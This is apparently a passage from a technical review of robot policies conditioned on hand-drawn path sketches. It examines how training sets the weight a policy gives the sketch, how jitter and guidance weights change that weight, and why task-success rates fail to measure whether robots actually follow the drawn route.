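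*Sketch-to-Skill* also starts from two drawings, ideally from viewpoints at right angles, but a neural network turns them into a 3D curve. The network learns from recordings of the robot moving freely, paired with the same motions projected into the two views. The robot follows the generated curves without feedback to collect demonstrations. Policies trained on these demonstrations by behaviour cloning succeeded in 80% of trials at pressing a button, 60% at pressing down a toaster lever and 36% at picking up and placing toast. Further training by trial and error raised the success rate on the toast task to about 80%, after some 30,000 interactions with the real robot. Since the drawings do not show when to close the gripper, the robot learned when to grasp during that training, and for a two-stage task users drew each stage separately.

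A depth camera measures the distance to the visible surface at each pixel. *3D HAMSTER* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with using these depths to lift a 2D path into 3D: every point lands on whatever surface is visible at its pixel. In the vase scene, a line meant to pass over the vase would end up on the table behind it. The original turn at (30, 20), which the vase hides, would end up on the vase.

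The planning model in Hwang and colleagues' system outputs two image coordinates and a distance from the camera in metres for each point on the path. A separate policy receives the path as coloured points in a 3D model of the scene. The researchers compared this system with the same policy given a 2D path lifted into 3D using depth, and with the policy on its own.

| Test | No path | 2D path, lifted by depth | Path with its own depth |
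|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, unchanged scenes | 53.8% | 49.5% | 62.9% |
| Simulation, average over all conditions | 36.6% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Real robot, pressing buttons | 38% | 60% | 80% |
| Real robot, pouring | 50% | 45% | 68% |
| Real robot, picking and placing | 30% | 46% | 62% |

The real-robot figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks. In two of the five rows, including pouring, where the height of the cup matters most, the lifted 2D path did worse than no path, so a path with the wrong depth can hurt performance. When Hwang and colleagues changed everything in the simulated scenes at once, both kinds of path reached only 7.2%.

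These rates measure task completion, not whether the hand kept to the route. The separate test of the planning model doesn't measure that either. It checks only where the hand grasps and where it lets go, so a path that ran through the vase between two correct endpoints would have passed. The model got both points within 10 cm of the recorded places in 65.5% of 148 episodes.

*3DWay* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids depth cameras. Its model marks the same few points of the motion in two ordinary camera images, and a program triangulates each point by finding where the rays from the two cameras through its marks meet. The marks therefore have to agree across the images. On ten simulated tasks that it had not trained on, the model succeeded in 64.0% of trials. A version that trained on single views and marked each image separately succeeded in 22.0%. A person who draws two sketches one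 after the other has a similar problem, since each line can look right on its own while the rays miss each other.

The method tolerates some error in the cameras' positions. When Huang and colleagues moved the simulated cameras after training, success fell to 61.6% for small shifts and 58.4% for large ones. The method still requires calibrated cameras, and objects can block either view. The points also don't specify orientation, so the robot always grasps from above when it executes them directly.

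In *3D HAMSTER* and *3DWay*, a model produces the path from a sentence, so the user doesn't have to specify depth but also can't draw the path. A user who wants the cup to go behind the vase must rely on the model to plan it that way. Predicted depths also introduce errors. *TraceGen* (2025), whose model predicts 3D paths that a robot arm then follows, reports that using a single scaling factor between predicted and measured depth often led to large errors when the hand moved towards or away from the camera. *TraceGen* addressed this by correcting each part of the image separately.

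*GT-VLA* (2026) keeps the 2D line and changes the policy instead. It warns that following the line blindly can do harm where depth, occlusion or contact matters, and it trains the policy to act without the line some of the time. The user still draws on one image, but the policy has learned to rely on the drawing less.

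## How training sets the weight a policy gives the sketch

Even a line that fixes every point in three dimensions affects the robot only as much as its training allows. Gu and colleagues trained RT-Trajectory with the behaviour-cloning loss, using the sketch s as the instruction:

L = − Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, s).

The training loss has no term for the distance between the robot's hand and the sketched line. During training the policy only predicts actions for recorded images, so there is no executed path to compare with the sketch.

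The sketch gains influence only because it helps to predict the recorded action, and information theory gives a limit on how much it can help. Let o stand for the images up to a given step, and H for entropy, the lowest average loss that a perfect predictor could reach. The most that the sketch can take off the loss is the conditional mutual information

I(a; s | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, s).

The sketch includes its endpoints e, meaning the places where the hand grasps and lets go, so this quantity splits into two parts:

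I(a; s | o) = I(a; e | o) + I(a; s | o, e).

The endpoints contribute I(a; e | o), and the route adds I(a; s | o, e) once the policy knows the endpoints.

### Why a policy could get by with the endpoints

Suppose the cup could go next to any of 17 objects with equal probability. Knowing the destination lowers a policy's average loss on that choice by ln 17 = 2.83. Suppose also that 98 of every 100 demonstrators moved straight to the destination and two swung out to the side. For a policy that already knows the endpoints, knowing the route lowers the average loss by only 0.098, so the endpoints reduce the loss 29 times as much. If half the demonstrators had swung out, knowing the route would lower the loss by 0.69.

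The policy also has to choose between routes only where they diverge. Once the hand has begun to swing out, recent camera frames show the swing, and the policy can predict the next action without the sketch.

A policy may still use the route, because the loss is lowest when it does. If the policy gives a swing outward a probability of 0.02, each demonstration that swings out adds 3.9 to the loss at the turn. A hindsight sketch also shows every small curve of the recorded motion. People don't steer a robot arm perfectly straight, so the sketch helps to predict small corrections even in direct demonstrations.

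Gu and colleagues describe one of their tests, with winding motions on a tabletop, as going beyond the "direct paths" in the training data, which suggests that the route was of little use during training. Still, the policy completed these motions, so it can't have used the endpoints alone. In another test, pushing an office chair, the sketch closely resembled many training recordings in which the gripper closes on an object at first contact. This sketch had no closing marker there, and the policy kept the gripper open. The sketch therefore outweighed a habit from training, although this test concerns a marker rather than a route.

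Researchers have studied the same weakness more closely in policies that follow language instructions. *CAST* (2025) states that an instruction must correlate with the action even when the observation is known, or the model may ignore the instruction and still predict the training data accurately. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested vision-language-action models on a benchmark built for this problem and found that they act on what the scene suggests instead of following the instruction. *DeRail* (2026) changed the instruction in the middle of a task and found that some robots continued the motion they had begun. In the extreme case, different instructions produced nearly the same actions. The differences between the instructions remained in the language part of the model but became much weaker in the part that produces the actions.

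*GT-VLA* offers closer evidence because its policy acts on a camera image with a trace painted over it. One model marks a target point on the image, and a second model draws the trace to that point. The researchers changed the training data by sometimes hiding the scene, sometimes hiding the trace, and slightly bending or shifting the trace. They also trained a version that received the target point but no trace. The table shows success rates on simulated tasks outside the training set.

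| Version | Goal tasks | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target point only, no trace | 32.2% | 39.6% | 20.8% | 30.9% |
| Trace, all three changes | 38.8% | 50.8% | 41.8% | 43.8% |
| Trace, scene never hidden | 38.4% | 29.0% | 24.4% | 30.6% |
| Trace, trace never hidden | 36.6% | 41.8% | 21.4% | 33.3% |
| Trace, trace never bent | 34.8% | 40.6% | 23.8% | 33.1% |

Leaving out any one of the changes lowered the policy's success rate to about that of the version given only the target. So painting the route on the image is not enough to make a policy benefit from it. But the target-only version received the target through a different channel, not on the image, so the comparison mixes the value of the route with the value of painting. A version with the target painted as a single dot would separate the two. The success rates also don't show which routes the robot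 took.

A more direct check is to change the route and watch the actions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Proprioceptive Sketches as Long-Horizon Intent for Generative Action Policies*, with a two-armed robot that hands over a loaf of bread near a barrier. Their policy generates a sketch of its own remaining motion, in joint angles instead of pixels, together with the next few actions. They kept the camera images and the random starting noise fixed and replaced the sketch with another.

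A sketch on the other side of the barrier moved the left tool's predicted position eight steps (one second) ahead by 10.5 mm. A different sketch of the same route moved it by 1.5 mm, and changing only the random noise moved it by 8.5 mm. The actions therefore depended on the route, but at that point the effect was only slightly larger than random variation. The test covered one recorded moment, and the robot didn't move.

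The same researchers show why success rates are a poor guide to how much a sketch influences a policy. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, the policy covered 69% of the target without a sketch and 79% with one. When they trained the policy to predict a sketch but blocked the actions from using it, it still covered 75%. More than half of the gain therefore came from the extra training task, not from following the sketch. The differences are small, and each version was trained only once.

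### Line and success never conflict in training

Gu and colleagues trained only on successful demonstrations, and a hindsight sketch always matches its recording, so following the sketch never conflicts with completing the task in the training data. A policy that would follow a line into a vase and one that would leave the line to go round it have the same loss if they predict the recorded actions equally well, so training does not favour either. What the policy does in a conflict depends on how the network happens to generalise.

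This follows from how hindsight sketches are made, but tests with imperfect lines give some idea of how RT-Trajectory generalises. It did better than the literal planner on pick tasks where the lines came from hand videos, which suggests that it corrected errors in the lines near the objects.

The mutual information suggests a reason. Demonstrators who pick up a cup all move towards it, so near the cup the camera image nearly determines the action and the line adds little information. Over an empty stretch of table, the image constrains the action much less, and the line adds more. A policy trained this way should therefore follow the line more closely in open space than near an object. That would suit many users, but it is an inference from the loss, and Gu and colleagues do not report comparing line-following in open space and near objects. Different demonstrations could change how much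 the policy relies on the line and the image.

### Random shifts teach the policy to cut corners

Some researchers, such as Zou and colleagues, jitter the training sketches to prepare a policy for imprecise drawing. The recorded action stays the same when the line moves, so the policy learns that the robot's hand need not follow the line exactly.

A simple model shows how much this can cost. Suppose the recorded routes between two points pass halfway at a sideways distance from the straight route that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The jitter shifts the line sideways by a normally distributed error with standard deviation τ. If the policy receives a line that is s centimetres off the straight route, its best estimate of the recorded distance is

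x = s · σ² / (σ² + τ²).

The table gives the resulting turn for a user who draws a bend of 20 cm on an empty table.

| Spread of recorded routes (σ) | No jitter | Jitter of 2 cm | Jitter of 4 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm | 4 cm |
| 10 cm | 20 cm | 19.2 cm | 17.2 cm |

Without jitter in the training sketches, the policy with the lowest loss follows the sketch completely, even if the demonstrations were nearly straight. A policy that relies on the endpoints instead could have lowered its loss by following the sketch. With jitter, cutting across corners in the sketch lowers the loss if the demonstrations were nearly straight, but the same jitter does little harm if they were varied.

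A real network may not follow this formula, especially for a bend ten times as large as the usual spread. The kind of jitter matters too. A policy can average out a fast wobble and recover the path underneath, so training on wobbles makes it ignore them. *GT-VLA* uses slow, smooth shifts, which the policy can't distinguish from a small detour that someone drew on purpose.

In *GT-VLA*, average success fell from 43.8% to 33.1% without jitter, which suggests that jitter helps. Another model draws the traces in that system and makes mistakes, so it is useful for the policy to tolerate errors in them. Jitter isn't always necessary, however. *RT-Trajectory* describes no jitter in training, yet its policy coped with the squiggly lines from hand videos.

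*GT-VLA* moved the target point at random by up to 32 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, and its system still generally outperformed the competing ones. At 64 pixels, success dropped sharply because the point often landed on the wrong object. The drawback of such tolerance is that a system might pick up the bowl even when a user deliberately marks the spot beside it.

### How MolmoAct learned to use a drawn trace

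A model pretrained on images and text has no built-in link between a painted line and a robot's motion. Lee and colleagues created that link with what they call trajectory-conditioned action data. For each step of a recording, a program paints the hand's future path on the camera image. The model receives this image and the written instruction and has to predict the recorded action, in the form

p(a | image with trace, instruction).

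The model outputs each part of the action as one of 256 values, like RT-1.

The pre-training set contains 10.5 million trajectory-conditioned samples from three collections of robot recordings: RT-1, BridgeData V2 and BC-Z. Another 10.5 million samples have no painted trace, and on these the model learns to predict depth, then its own trace, and then the action. Smaller sets train the model to predict depth alone (1.5 million samples), to predict traces alone (1.5 million) and to answer general questions about web images (2 million). Lee and colleagues drew 40% of each training batch from the trajectory-conditioned samples. Training ran for 100,000 batches of 512 samples, so the model saw each trajectory-conditioned sample about twice on average.

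They then added a million trajectory-conditioned samples from their own recordings of household tasks. When they adapt the model to a new task, they convert that task's 30 to 50 demonstrations in the same way.

All of this is behaviour cloning with hindsight traces, so the arguments about RT-Trajectory apply here too. MolmoAct's trace may have even less influence, because the model also receives a sentence such as "put the bowl in the sink", which already specifies much of what the endpoints would. In the notation above, the sentence joins o on the right of the bar and leaves less for the trace to explain. Lee and colleagues tested steering with two bowls, an ambiguous sentence and a drawn trace pointing to one of the bowls. The model could pass that test by using only the end of the trace.

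The five-point limit also adds a kind of jitter. In the earlier example, a hand leaves a straight route at step 22, swings out, and returns at step 28. The second point of the trace painted at step 22 falls at step 26 or 27, when the hand is already on its way back, so the first segment leaves the straight route at a much shallower angle than the hand does. The policy learns from such samples that the hand may turn more sharply than the line. Errors by the model that locates the gripper add to the mismatch.

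The steering data also lacks traces that begin behind the hand, because in training the trace always starts at the hand's current position. Such a trace appears if the program keeps painting a user's whole drawing after the hand has moved.

### Turning an input up or down at run time

Training sets how strongly an input affects the actions, but a designer can change that strength afterwards with a guidance weight. The method comes from image generators. The model computes its output twice, with the input and without it, and then moves along the difference:

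output = output without + w · (output with − output without).

A weight of 0 removes the input, 1 gives the original model, and anything above 1 amplifies the input. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the same calculation applies to the log probabilities. Suppose a policy has a 0.6 probability of swinging out at the start of a drawn bend, and a 0.1 probability of doing so without the line. A weight of 2 raises the probability to 0.95, and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 0.29.

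Amplifying the sketch's effect requires a policy that also works without a sketch. RT-Trajectory always trained with a sketch, whereas *GT-VLA*'s policy sometimes trained with the trace hidden. More importantly, amplification has no effect if the policy ignores the sketch, because two different sketches then produce the same action, and any multiple of the difference between them is zero.

Work on sentence instructions shows further limits. *When Vision Overrides Language* strengthens the sentence's influence in this way and reduces the failures it targets, but its method needs extra computation and can't create a skill that the policy lacks. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that strengthening this influence need not help the robot reach the named object. A sentence can lead a model to the object in the current image or to a familiar motion that the model associates with the sentence,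 and ordinary guidance can amplify both. The paper's method strengthens the link to the object and separately weakens the link to the familiar motion.

The same danger applies to drawings, because amplifying the difference between the actions with and without a sketch strengthens the influence of the endpoints as well as the route. To strengthen only the route's influence, a designer could instead use the difference between the actions for the drawn line and those for a straight line between the same endpoints.

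In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) add a guidance weight to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes a short explanation of the situation and then plans a path. The weight controls how strongly the explanation affects the plan. They tested fixed weights and a controller that chooses a weight at each step of computing the plan. To train the controller, they tried each possible weight at each step, completed the plan and scored it against the recorded human drive. The table shows the error of the plans and the results of 300 simulated drives. A drive passes if the car neither causes a collision nor leaves the road.

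| Weight on the written reasoning | Error against recorded drives | Drives passed | Collisions caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (text removed) | 1.13 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 (original model) | 1.17 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 0.98 | 262 | 7 |

The original strength wasn't the best, and removing the text made driving worse even though it slightly reduced the error. On another set of driving scenes, doubling the weight gave the lowest score of any fixed weight. The gain in simulated drives is uncertain, because a gap of ten drives would appear by chance in about one comparison in four if the original model and the controller were equally good and their runs independent.

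These results concern text the model writes for itself, not lines a person draws. Seo and Joa reduce the text's weight because the text is often wrong, and they judge the outcome by similarity to human driving. Reducing the weight of a user's sketch for the same reason would mean overriding the user. The study does support the narrower point that the weight an input acquires in training needn't be the one that works best.

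### Do actions follow stated reasoning?

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action. The distinction also applies to sketches, because a sketch can raise the success rate even if the robot doesn't follow the drawn route.

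Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of the Alpamayo driving model on 200 scenes. One had learned from demonstrations, and the other had also received rewards for planning paths close to the recorded ones. An annotator judged whether the two models' written explanations differed and whether each one fitted the scene. The extra training often improved the planned path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. Sideways error fell most reliably when the explanation had improved too, so they call the link between explanation and path weak and inconclusive. They didn't edit the explanations to see whether the path changed, so this part of the study doesn't show that the model ignores what it writes.

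They then trained a second model to check whether each step of the explanation fitted the scene, the step before it and the final path, and used its score as a reward. On held-out driving scenes, this raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% over a method that only aligned text with actions and by 18% over training on path error. On edited scenes with rare events, the driving model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model.

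They also prove that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model can write an explanation that fits its action perfectly and still choose the action in some other way. Similarly, a policy that always takes the direct route matches every sketch in a set of direct lines, and only a sketch with a bend would show that it isn't following them.

All of this again concerns text. A mismatch in a driving model means that the explanation it wrote doesn't describe its decision, whereas a sketch usually comes from outside the policy, so a mismatch means that the robot didn't carry out an instruction.

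### Training changes that could raise adherence

*Indirect demonstrations.* If demonstrators took many different routes between the same endpoints, the route would carry more information, and training would push the policy to use it more. In the model above, this raises σ. Collecting such data by hand is slow, but software can produce some of it. *CLIP-RT* (2024), which trains robots to follow sentences, varies the robot's motion between the waypoints of a demonstration and records new images as it moves. It also pushes the gripper off course near a waypoint and keeps only the recovery as training data. Both methods are meant to make the robot more robust, but hindsight sketches of the varied motions would also give a policy several lines for the same task. The recoveries would need to be used carefully, because they teach the robot to return to the demonstrated waypoint regardless of the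 line the user has drawn.

Hiding the camera image, the main competing input, makes the policy take its action from the trace. In *GT-VLA*, leaving this out caused the largest average drop, 13.2 percentage points, but almost no drop on the goal tasks. *GT-VLA* also sorts failed trials by the part of the system that went wrong first, and attributes between 0.6% and 8.3% to a policy that didn't follow its trace. That is encouraging, but the figure leaves out trials that succeeded on a different route. The system also regularly redraws the trace from the hand's current position, even if the hand has drifted away from the previous trace.

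Training data can make a policy rely on the sketch by pairing the same scene with different lines, each with an action that fits it. Under behaviour cloning, pairing recorded actions with random sketches would instead teach the policy that the line is unreliable. *CAST* varies the action in this way with language instructions instead of sketches. It takes a moment from a recording, adds a new instruction, and uses a simpler policy to generate a short stretch of action that fits it. The main policy then sees several instructions with different actions for the same image, so it can't predict the action from the image alone. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* lists demonstrations of this kind among the methods that can reduce reliance on shortcuts.

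For drawn lines, generating the new action may be easier in open space, where a program can compute the movement that follows a new line. This wouldn't work near objects, where the result depends on contact. *CAST* also generates only short stretches of action and no new images, so the training data wouldn't include images from the middle of a long detour.

*A reward for following the line.* In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error from a score, and the score can include the distance to the line. The path term in AnyUser's loss is a related idea without the trials. *EmbodMocap* (2026) trains a simulated character to walk along a path with the reward

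r = exp(−2 · d²),

where d is the distance between the character and the point where it should be at that moment. If d is in metres, a character that is half a metre off receives 0.61 instead of 1. For a robot arm this reward would be far too lenient. Being 8 cm off, as at the corner cut at (30, 12), would still earn 0.987. To halve the reward at 8 cm, the factor 2 would have to rise to about 108. The reward also penalises a character that is on the path but late, which doesn't suit a sketch that leaves the duration open.

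*LineRides* avoids the timing problem for its bicycle robot by measuring progress in distance travelled. The robot earns a reward for getting closer to the next waypoint. Once it has travelled far enough that it should have reached the waypoint, the program ends the attempt if the robot is too far from it.

In the vase scene, the drawn corner lies 36 cm along the line. A hand that turned at (30, 12) would be about 10 cm from the corner after travelling 36 cm, so a 5 cm margin would end the attempt. A wider margin lets the robot keep learning when it can't follow the line exactly, which is often physically impossible on a bicycle.

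Such a reward would penalise an arm policy when the hand leaves the line, which behaviour cloning does not do. It would do so even when the line misses the cup, so the designer has to add a reward for completing the task and choose how to weight the two.

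## Whether studies measure how closely robots follow the sketch

Rewarding a robot for following a sketched line, or checking whether a trained policy does so, requires measuring how far the robot's hand strays from the line. Gu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues instead report how often the robot completed the task or how much of it the robot completed, regardless of route. *AnyUser* scores path-following and task completion separately.

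### Measures of adherence

The simplest measure is endpoint error, the distance between where the hand stops and where the sketch ends. It doesn't measure the path in between, so a detour has the same error as the direct route if both stop at the same place.

Mean deviation is the average distance between the executed path and the sketch. Computing it requires pairing each point on the executed path with a point on the sketch, and the result depends on the pairing. In the vase scene, every route runs steadily from left to right, so points with the same x can be paired, but this doesn't work for a line that doubles back. Pairing by time penalises a robot that follows the line slowly. Pairing each hand position with the nearest point on the line ignores the order in which the line was drawn. If a user draws three passes of a sponge over the same 20 cm of table and the robot makes only one,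 the mean deviation is 0 because every point the robot visits lies on the line.

The Fréchet distance accounts for the order of points along each path but not the speed. The usual illustration is a person walking one path while a dog on a leash walks the other. Both may pause, but neither may go backwards along its path, and the Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. For the sponge it is 10 cm, because the leash can be shortest if the dog waits halfway along its path while the person follows the back-and-forth one.

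Gu and colleagues use the discrete version, for paths stored as lists of points P = (p₀, …, pₘ) and Q = (q₀, …, qₙ):

FD(P, Q) = max( d(p₀, q₀), min{ FD(P′, Q′), FD(P, Q′), FD(P′, Q) } ),

where d is the ordinary distance between two points and P′ is P without its first point. The minimum picks the best next move, in which both walkers step forward or only one of them does. If one path has a single point left, only the other walker can step. If both do, FD is the distance between those two points.

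For example, suppose a sketch passes through (0, 0), (30, 20) and (60, 0), in cm, and a robot that ignores it passes through (0, 0), (30, 0) and (60, 0). If two walkers, one on each path, step together, they are 0, 20 and 0 cm apart. If one steps first, they are at least 30 cm apart at that moment, so the Fréchet distance is 20 cm.

The points have to be close together for this measure to work. Suppose the robot follows the sketch perfectly and the log has five points, including (15, 10). That point has to pair with the sketch's point at (0, 0) or (30, 20), which are both 18 cm away, so a perfect run scores 18 cm. MolmoAct's traces have at most five points, so applying the measure to them would first require adding points along the straight segments between them.

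With a tolerance band, a robot passes if its hand stays within a set distance of the drawn line for the whole route. A less strict version measures the share of the route inside the band.

Studies can measure all of these distances in the camera image or in the real scene, but only a three-dimensional comparison can distinguish a hand passing over the vase from one passing behind it.

### Three runs past the vase

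Suppose the user draws the bent line through (30, 20) and the robot makes one of three runs. On the straight run, it ignores the bend. On the wide detour, it turns at (30, 30) instead of (30, 20). On the run with a dip, it follows the line exactly until x = 25, swings in to (30, 4) and returns to the line at x = 35. All three runs end at the destination, but the straight run and the run with a dip hit the vase, because the centre of the cup has to stay at least 9 cm from the centre of the vase to clear it.

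| Measure | Straight run | Wide detour | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint error | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Mean sideways gap at equal x | 10 cm | 5 cm | 1.3 cm |
| Largest sideways gap at equal x | 20 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| Fréchet distance, closely spaced points | 20 cm | 10 cm | 13.3 cm |
| Share of the route with a sideways gap of at most 5 cm | 25% | 50% | 89% |
| Whole route within 5 cm | no | no | no |
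| Whole route within 25 cm | yes | yes | yes |
| Hits the vase | yes | no | yes |

The mean gap is smallest for the dip because the robot leaves the line for only 10 of the 60 cm. On a 3 m route, the same dip would give a mean gap of only 0.3 cm. The share of the route with a gap of at most 5 cm also makes the same dip look less serious on a longer route.

The largest gap and the Fréchet distance both rank the wide detour first. The dip's Fréchet distance is smaller than its largest sideways gap because the leash can run diagonally to a nearer part of the line. But no cut-off on either measure separates safe runs from unsafe ones in general. For example, a detour that turned at (30, 40) would be safe, and both measures would put it at 20 cm, behind the dip.

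The narrow band rejects all three runs, and the wide band accepts all three, including the one straight through the vase. A band that allowed 5 cm towards the vase and 10 cm away from it would accept only the wide detour, which is what most users would want here. But someone would have to set the limit for each side, because the line doesn't show which side needs the tighter one.

If the scoring looks only at where the cup ends up, the success rate counts all three runs as successes.

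### What the RT-Trajectory tests measured

In their tests of the seven unseen skills, Gu and colleagues used a photograph of each scene's starting arrangement to put the objects back in place, then ran RT-Trajectory with a hand-drawn sketch. They compared the results with three policies that receive no sketch. RT-1 and RT-2 take a sentence, and RT-2 was also trained on a large collection of questions about web images. RT-1-Goal has the same network as RT-Trajectory but takes a picture of the finished scene.

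| Policy | Instruction | Success on unseen skills |
|---|---|---|
| RT-Trajectory, with height colour | sketch | 67% |
| RT-Trajectory, 2D | sketch | 50% |
| RT-1-Goal | picture of the finished scene | 26% |
| RT-1 | sentence | 17% |
| RT-2 | sentence | 11% |

The table supports the paper's main claim, that a drawn path helps a policy do tasks it hasn't seen, but it doesn't show that the robot followed the path. A sketch can also help by marking where to grasp and let go, the information in it that matters most for completing a task.

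RT-1-Goal, which is given a picture of the result, succeeded in 50% of its attempts to push the chair, while the policy given a 2D sketch never succeeded. The baseline figures are also uncertain. RT-1's 17% success rate on the chair is impossible with the ten scenes that Gu and colleagues list for that task, so the number of trials must have differed.

The search for working sketches on a spare policy also affects what the success rates mean. It kept or discarded each sketch based on whether the spare policy completed the task, regardless of how closely the policy followed the sketch. The 67% success rate therefore applies to sketches already tuned on a similar policy, and a user's first drawing would probably do worse. Gu and colleagues describe no such search over sentences for RT-1 and RT-2.

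They call the search "prompt engineering" and present it as an advantage, because a user whose robot fails can redraw the line instead of retraining the policy. Redrawing helps the robot complete tasks, but the new line may no longer be the path the user had in mind.

### Fréchet distance between the wrong pair of paths

Gu and colleagues used Fréchet distance to compare the robot's executed paths with the paths in the training data, not with the sketches, because they wanted to know how new the test motions were. For each test run, they compared the hand's 3D positions with every training path and retrieved the ten most similar paths. The measure left out the hand's orientation and the opening and closing of the gripper.

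Most of the nearest training paths for closing the top drawer, a familiar skill, came from that same skill. The nearest paths for the unseen skills came from different skills and were generally further away. Even when the paths had similar shapes, the height of the first grasp often differed.

These results suggest that the policy did more than replay a stored motion, but they don't show that the new motion matched the sketch. A robot that strayed from its sketch could also end up far from every training path, and so would count as performing a new motion.

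Gu and colleagues could have measured how closely the robot followed the sketches with little more than they already had. They logged the hand's position, and their labelling program turns such logs into lines on the camera image. Applying it to the test runs would have produced an executed line to compare with each drawn one. With height annotations, the comparison could have been made in three dimensions, at least roughly.

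The claim that the policy follows its sketches closely rests on pictures. A figure caption in the appendix states that the policy can "follow the desired trajectories closely". But the caption also says that the lines in the figure are the executed path and similar training paths, so a reader can't compare the executed path with the drawn one.

The figure contains some evidence that the sketch influenced the motion. In one run, the sketch led down to a bottle and the robot went down to it, even though the nearest training paths all came from closing the middle drawer, where the hand stays higher. But the robot could also have located the bottle from the camera image, so the sketch may not have been the only reason.

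Gu and colleagues' comparison with a planner that follows every path literally shows why success rates can't stand in for adherence. With paths from videos of human hands, the planner succeeded in 42% of picks, 0% of drawer openings and 25% of towel folds, while the policy with height colour reached 100%, 90% and 75%. (The paper gives the planner's average as 39%, but the three rates average 22%.) With paths from a language model, the planner averaged 60% and the policy 58%. The planner's success rate therefore depended heavily on the quality of the path. If success rates measured adherence, the planner would be the worst method at following the paths from videos and the best at following those from the language model, even though it followed both literally.

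### Which bowl the robot picked up

Lee and colleagues tested steering by putting a clean bowl and a dirty bowl in front of a robot running MolmoAct and giving an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl". After the model planned a path to one bowl, a person tried to redirect it to the other, either by drawing a trace on the image or by rewording the instruction. Lee and colleagues also tried rewording with π0-FAST, a competing vision-language-action model, and ran 15 trials of each method.

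The paper reports a success rate of 75% for the drawn trace. This is an average of scores for partial progress, and the results for each trial show what went into it:

| Outcome | Score | Drawn trace | New sentence | New sentence, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted the right bowl | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Grasped it but didn't lift it | 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only moved towards it | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
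| None of these | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Average score | | 75% | 41% | 13% |

With a trace, the robot lifted the right bowl in 7 of 15 trials (47%). The trace still clearly affected the robot's choice. In 14 trials, the robot moved towards the bowl the person had marked, although the model had first planned to go to the other one. With a new sentence, it did so in 9 trials.

None of the scores depends on the robot's route. If a person drew a trace that swung wide before reaching the dirty bowl and the robot went straight there, the robot would still receive the full score. In half of the demonstrations for this task, Lee and colleagues had the people steering the robot take alternative paths to the bowl so that the model would learn how the shape of a trace relates to the motion, but the test doesn't show whether it did.

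Lee and colleagues comment on adherence only once, in the appendix. They observed, without giving distances, that the robot often follows the intended path as seen in the image but moves imprecisely towards or away from the camera. This is consistent with the sketch being a flat line, which doesn't specify depth.

In another test, ten participants wrote 87 instructions for 30 pictures from the internet, and several models drew a trace for each instruction. In more than 1,000 votes, people preferred MolmoAct's traces to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and HAMSTER, a system in which one model draws a path from a sentence and a separate policy carries it out. The votes show which traces people considered good answers to the instructions, but no robot followed any of the traces.

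### Partial measures in other systems

Some studies measure one part of the process that turns a drawing into motion. *L2D2* divides each task into stages and reports the share that the robot completed, so a robot that reaches a block but fails to lift it scores 50%. This score gives little information about the robot's path, but the drawings in *L2D2* are training examples, and users want the robot to improve on them.

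*Sketch-to-Skill* reports an error for the network that turns two drawings into a 3D curve, the robot's planned path. This error does not measure how closely the robot follows the curve. The robot's motion can still differ from it, especially after further training by trial and error, which rewards the robot for completing the task.

Hwang and colleagues' test of their path planner effectively measures only endpoint error. The failure analysis in *GT-VLA* comes closer to measuring adherence, but it leaves out runs that strayed from the trace and still succeeded, which in the vase scene would be the runs the user most needs to know about.

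### Completion and adherence in AnyUser

*AnyUser* reports both how often the robot completed the task and how often it also kept to the drawn line. The system is quite different from RT-Trajectory. A user photographs a room or a table, draws on the photograph and may add a short sentence. A program splits the line into segments of at most half a metre, starting a new one at every turn of more than 30 degrees. For each segment, a network picks one of seven commands: drive forward, turn left or right by 45 or 90 degrees, check the space under an obstacle, or cover an area. Ordinary controllers carry out the command. When the command is to drive forward, the robot advances in steps of 5 cm until it reaches the end of the segment or an obstacle stops it.

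In AnyUser, the sketched line enters the control program directly, and the end of each segment determines when the robot stops, whatever the network has learned. In RT-Trajectory, the line affects the motion only through the network's choice of each small arm movement. AnyUser's scores are not evidence of how closely RT-Trajectory follows a sketch, but they show how much task completion and adherence to the sketch can differ.

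Trained judges assign four scores:

- *Task completion* is the share of attempted tasks in which the robot achieved the main goal without help. Small departures from the line don't count against it.
- *Strict task adherence* is the share of attempted tasks that the robot completed while also staying close to the line. The paper gives a band of 25 cm on either side as an example for mopping a floor, and 5 cm for wiping a table.
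- *Step success* is the share of segments for which the robot carried out the right command.
- *Strict step adherence* is the share of successful segments in which the robot also kept to the line, within small local tolerances.

Strict task adherence is measured over all attempted tasks, while strict step adherence excludes failed segments. The table gives the results, including the share of completed tasks that kept to the line, which is calculated from the two task scores.

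| Sketch | Step success | Strict step adherence | Task completion | Strict task adherence | Completed tasks that kept to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 2 corners) | 84.3% | 76.9% | 74.6% | 62.5% | 84% |
| Medium (3–5 corners) | 84.7% | 77.1% | 60.2% | 47.9% | 80% |
| Long (6 or more corners) | 84.4% | 76.9% | 46.7% | 33.5% | 72% |

On long sketches, the robot left the band in more than a quarter of the tasks counted as completed, which the completion rate alone does not show. The gap between completion and adherence is 12 to 13 percentage points at all three sketch lengths, but it makes up a larger share of completed tasks as sketches get longer.

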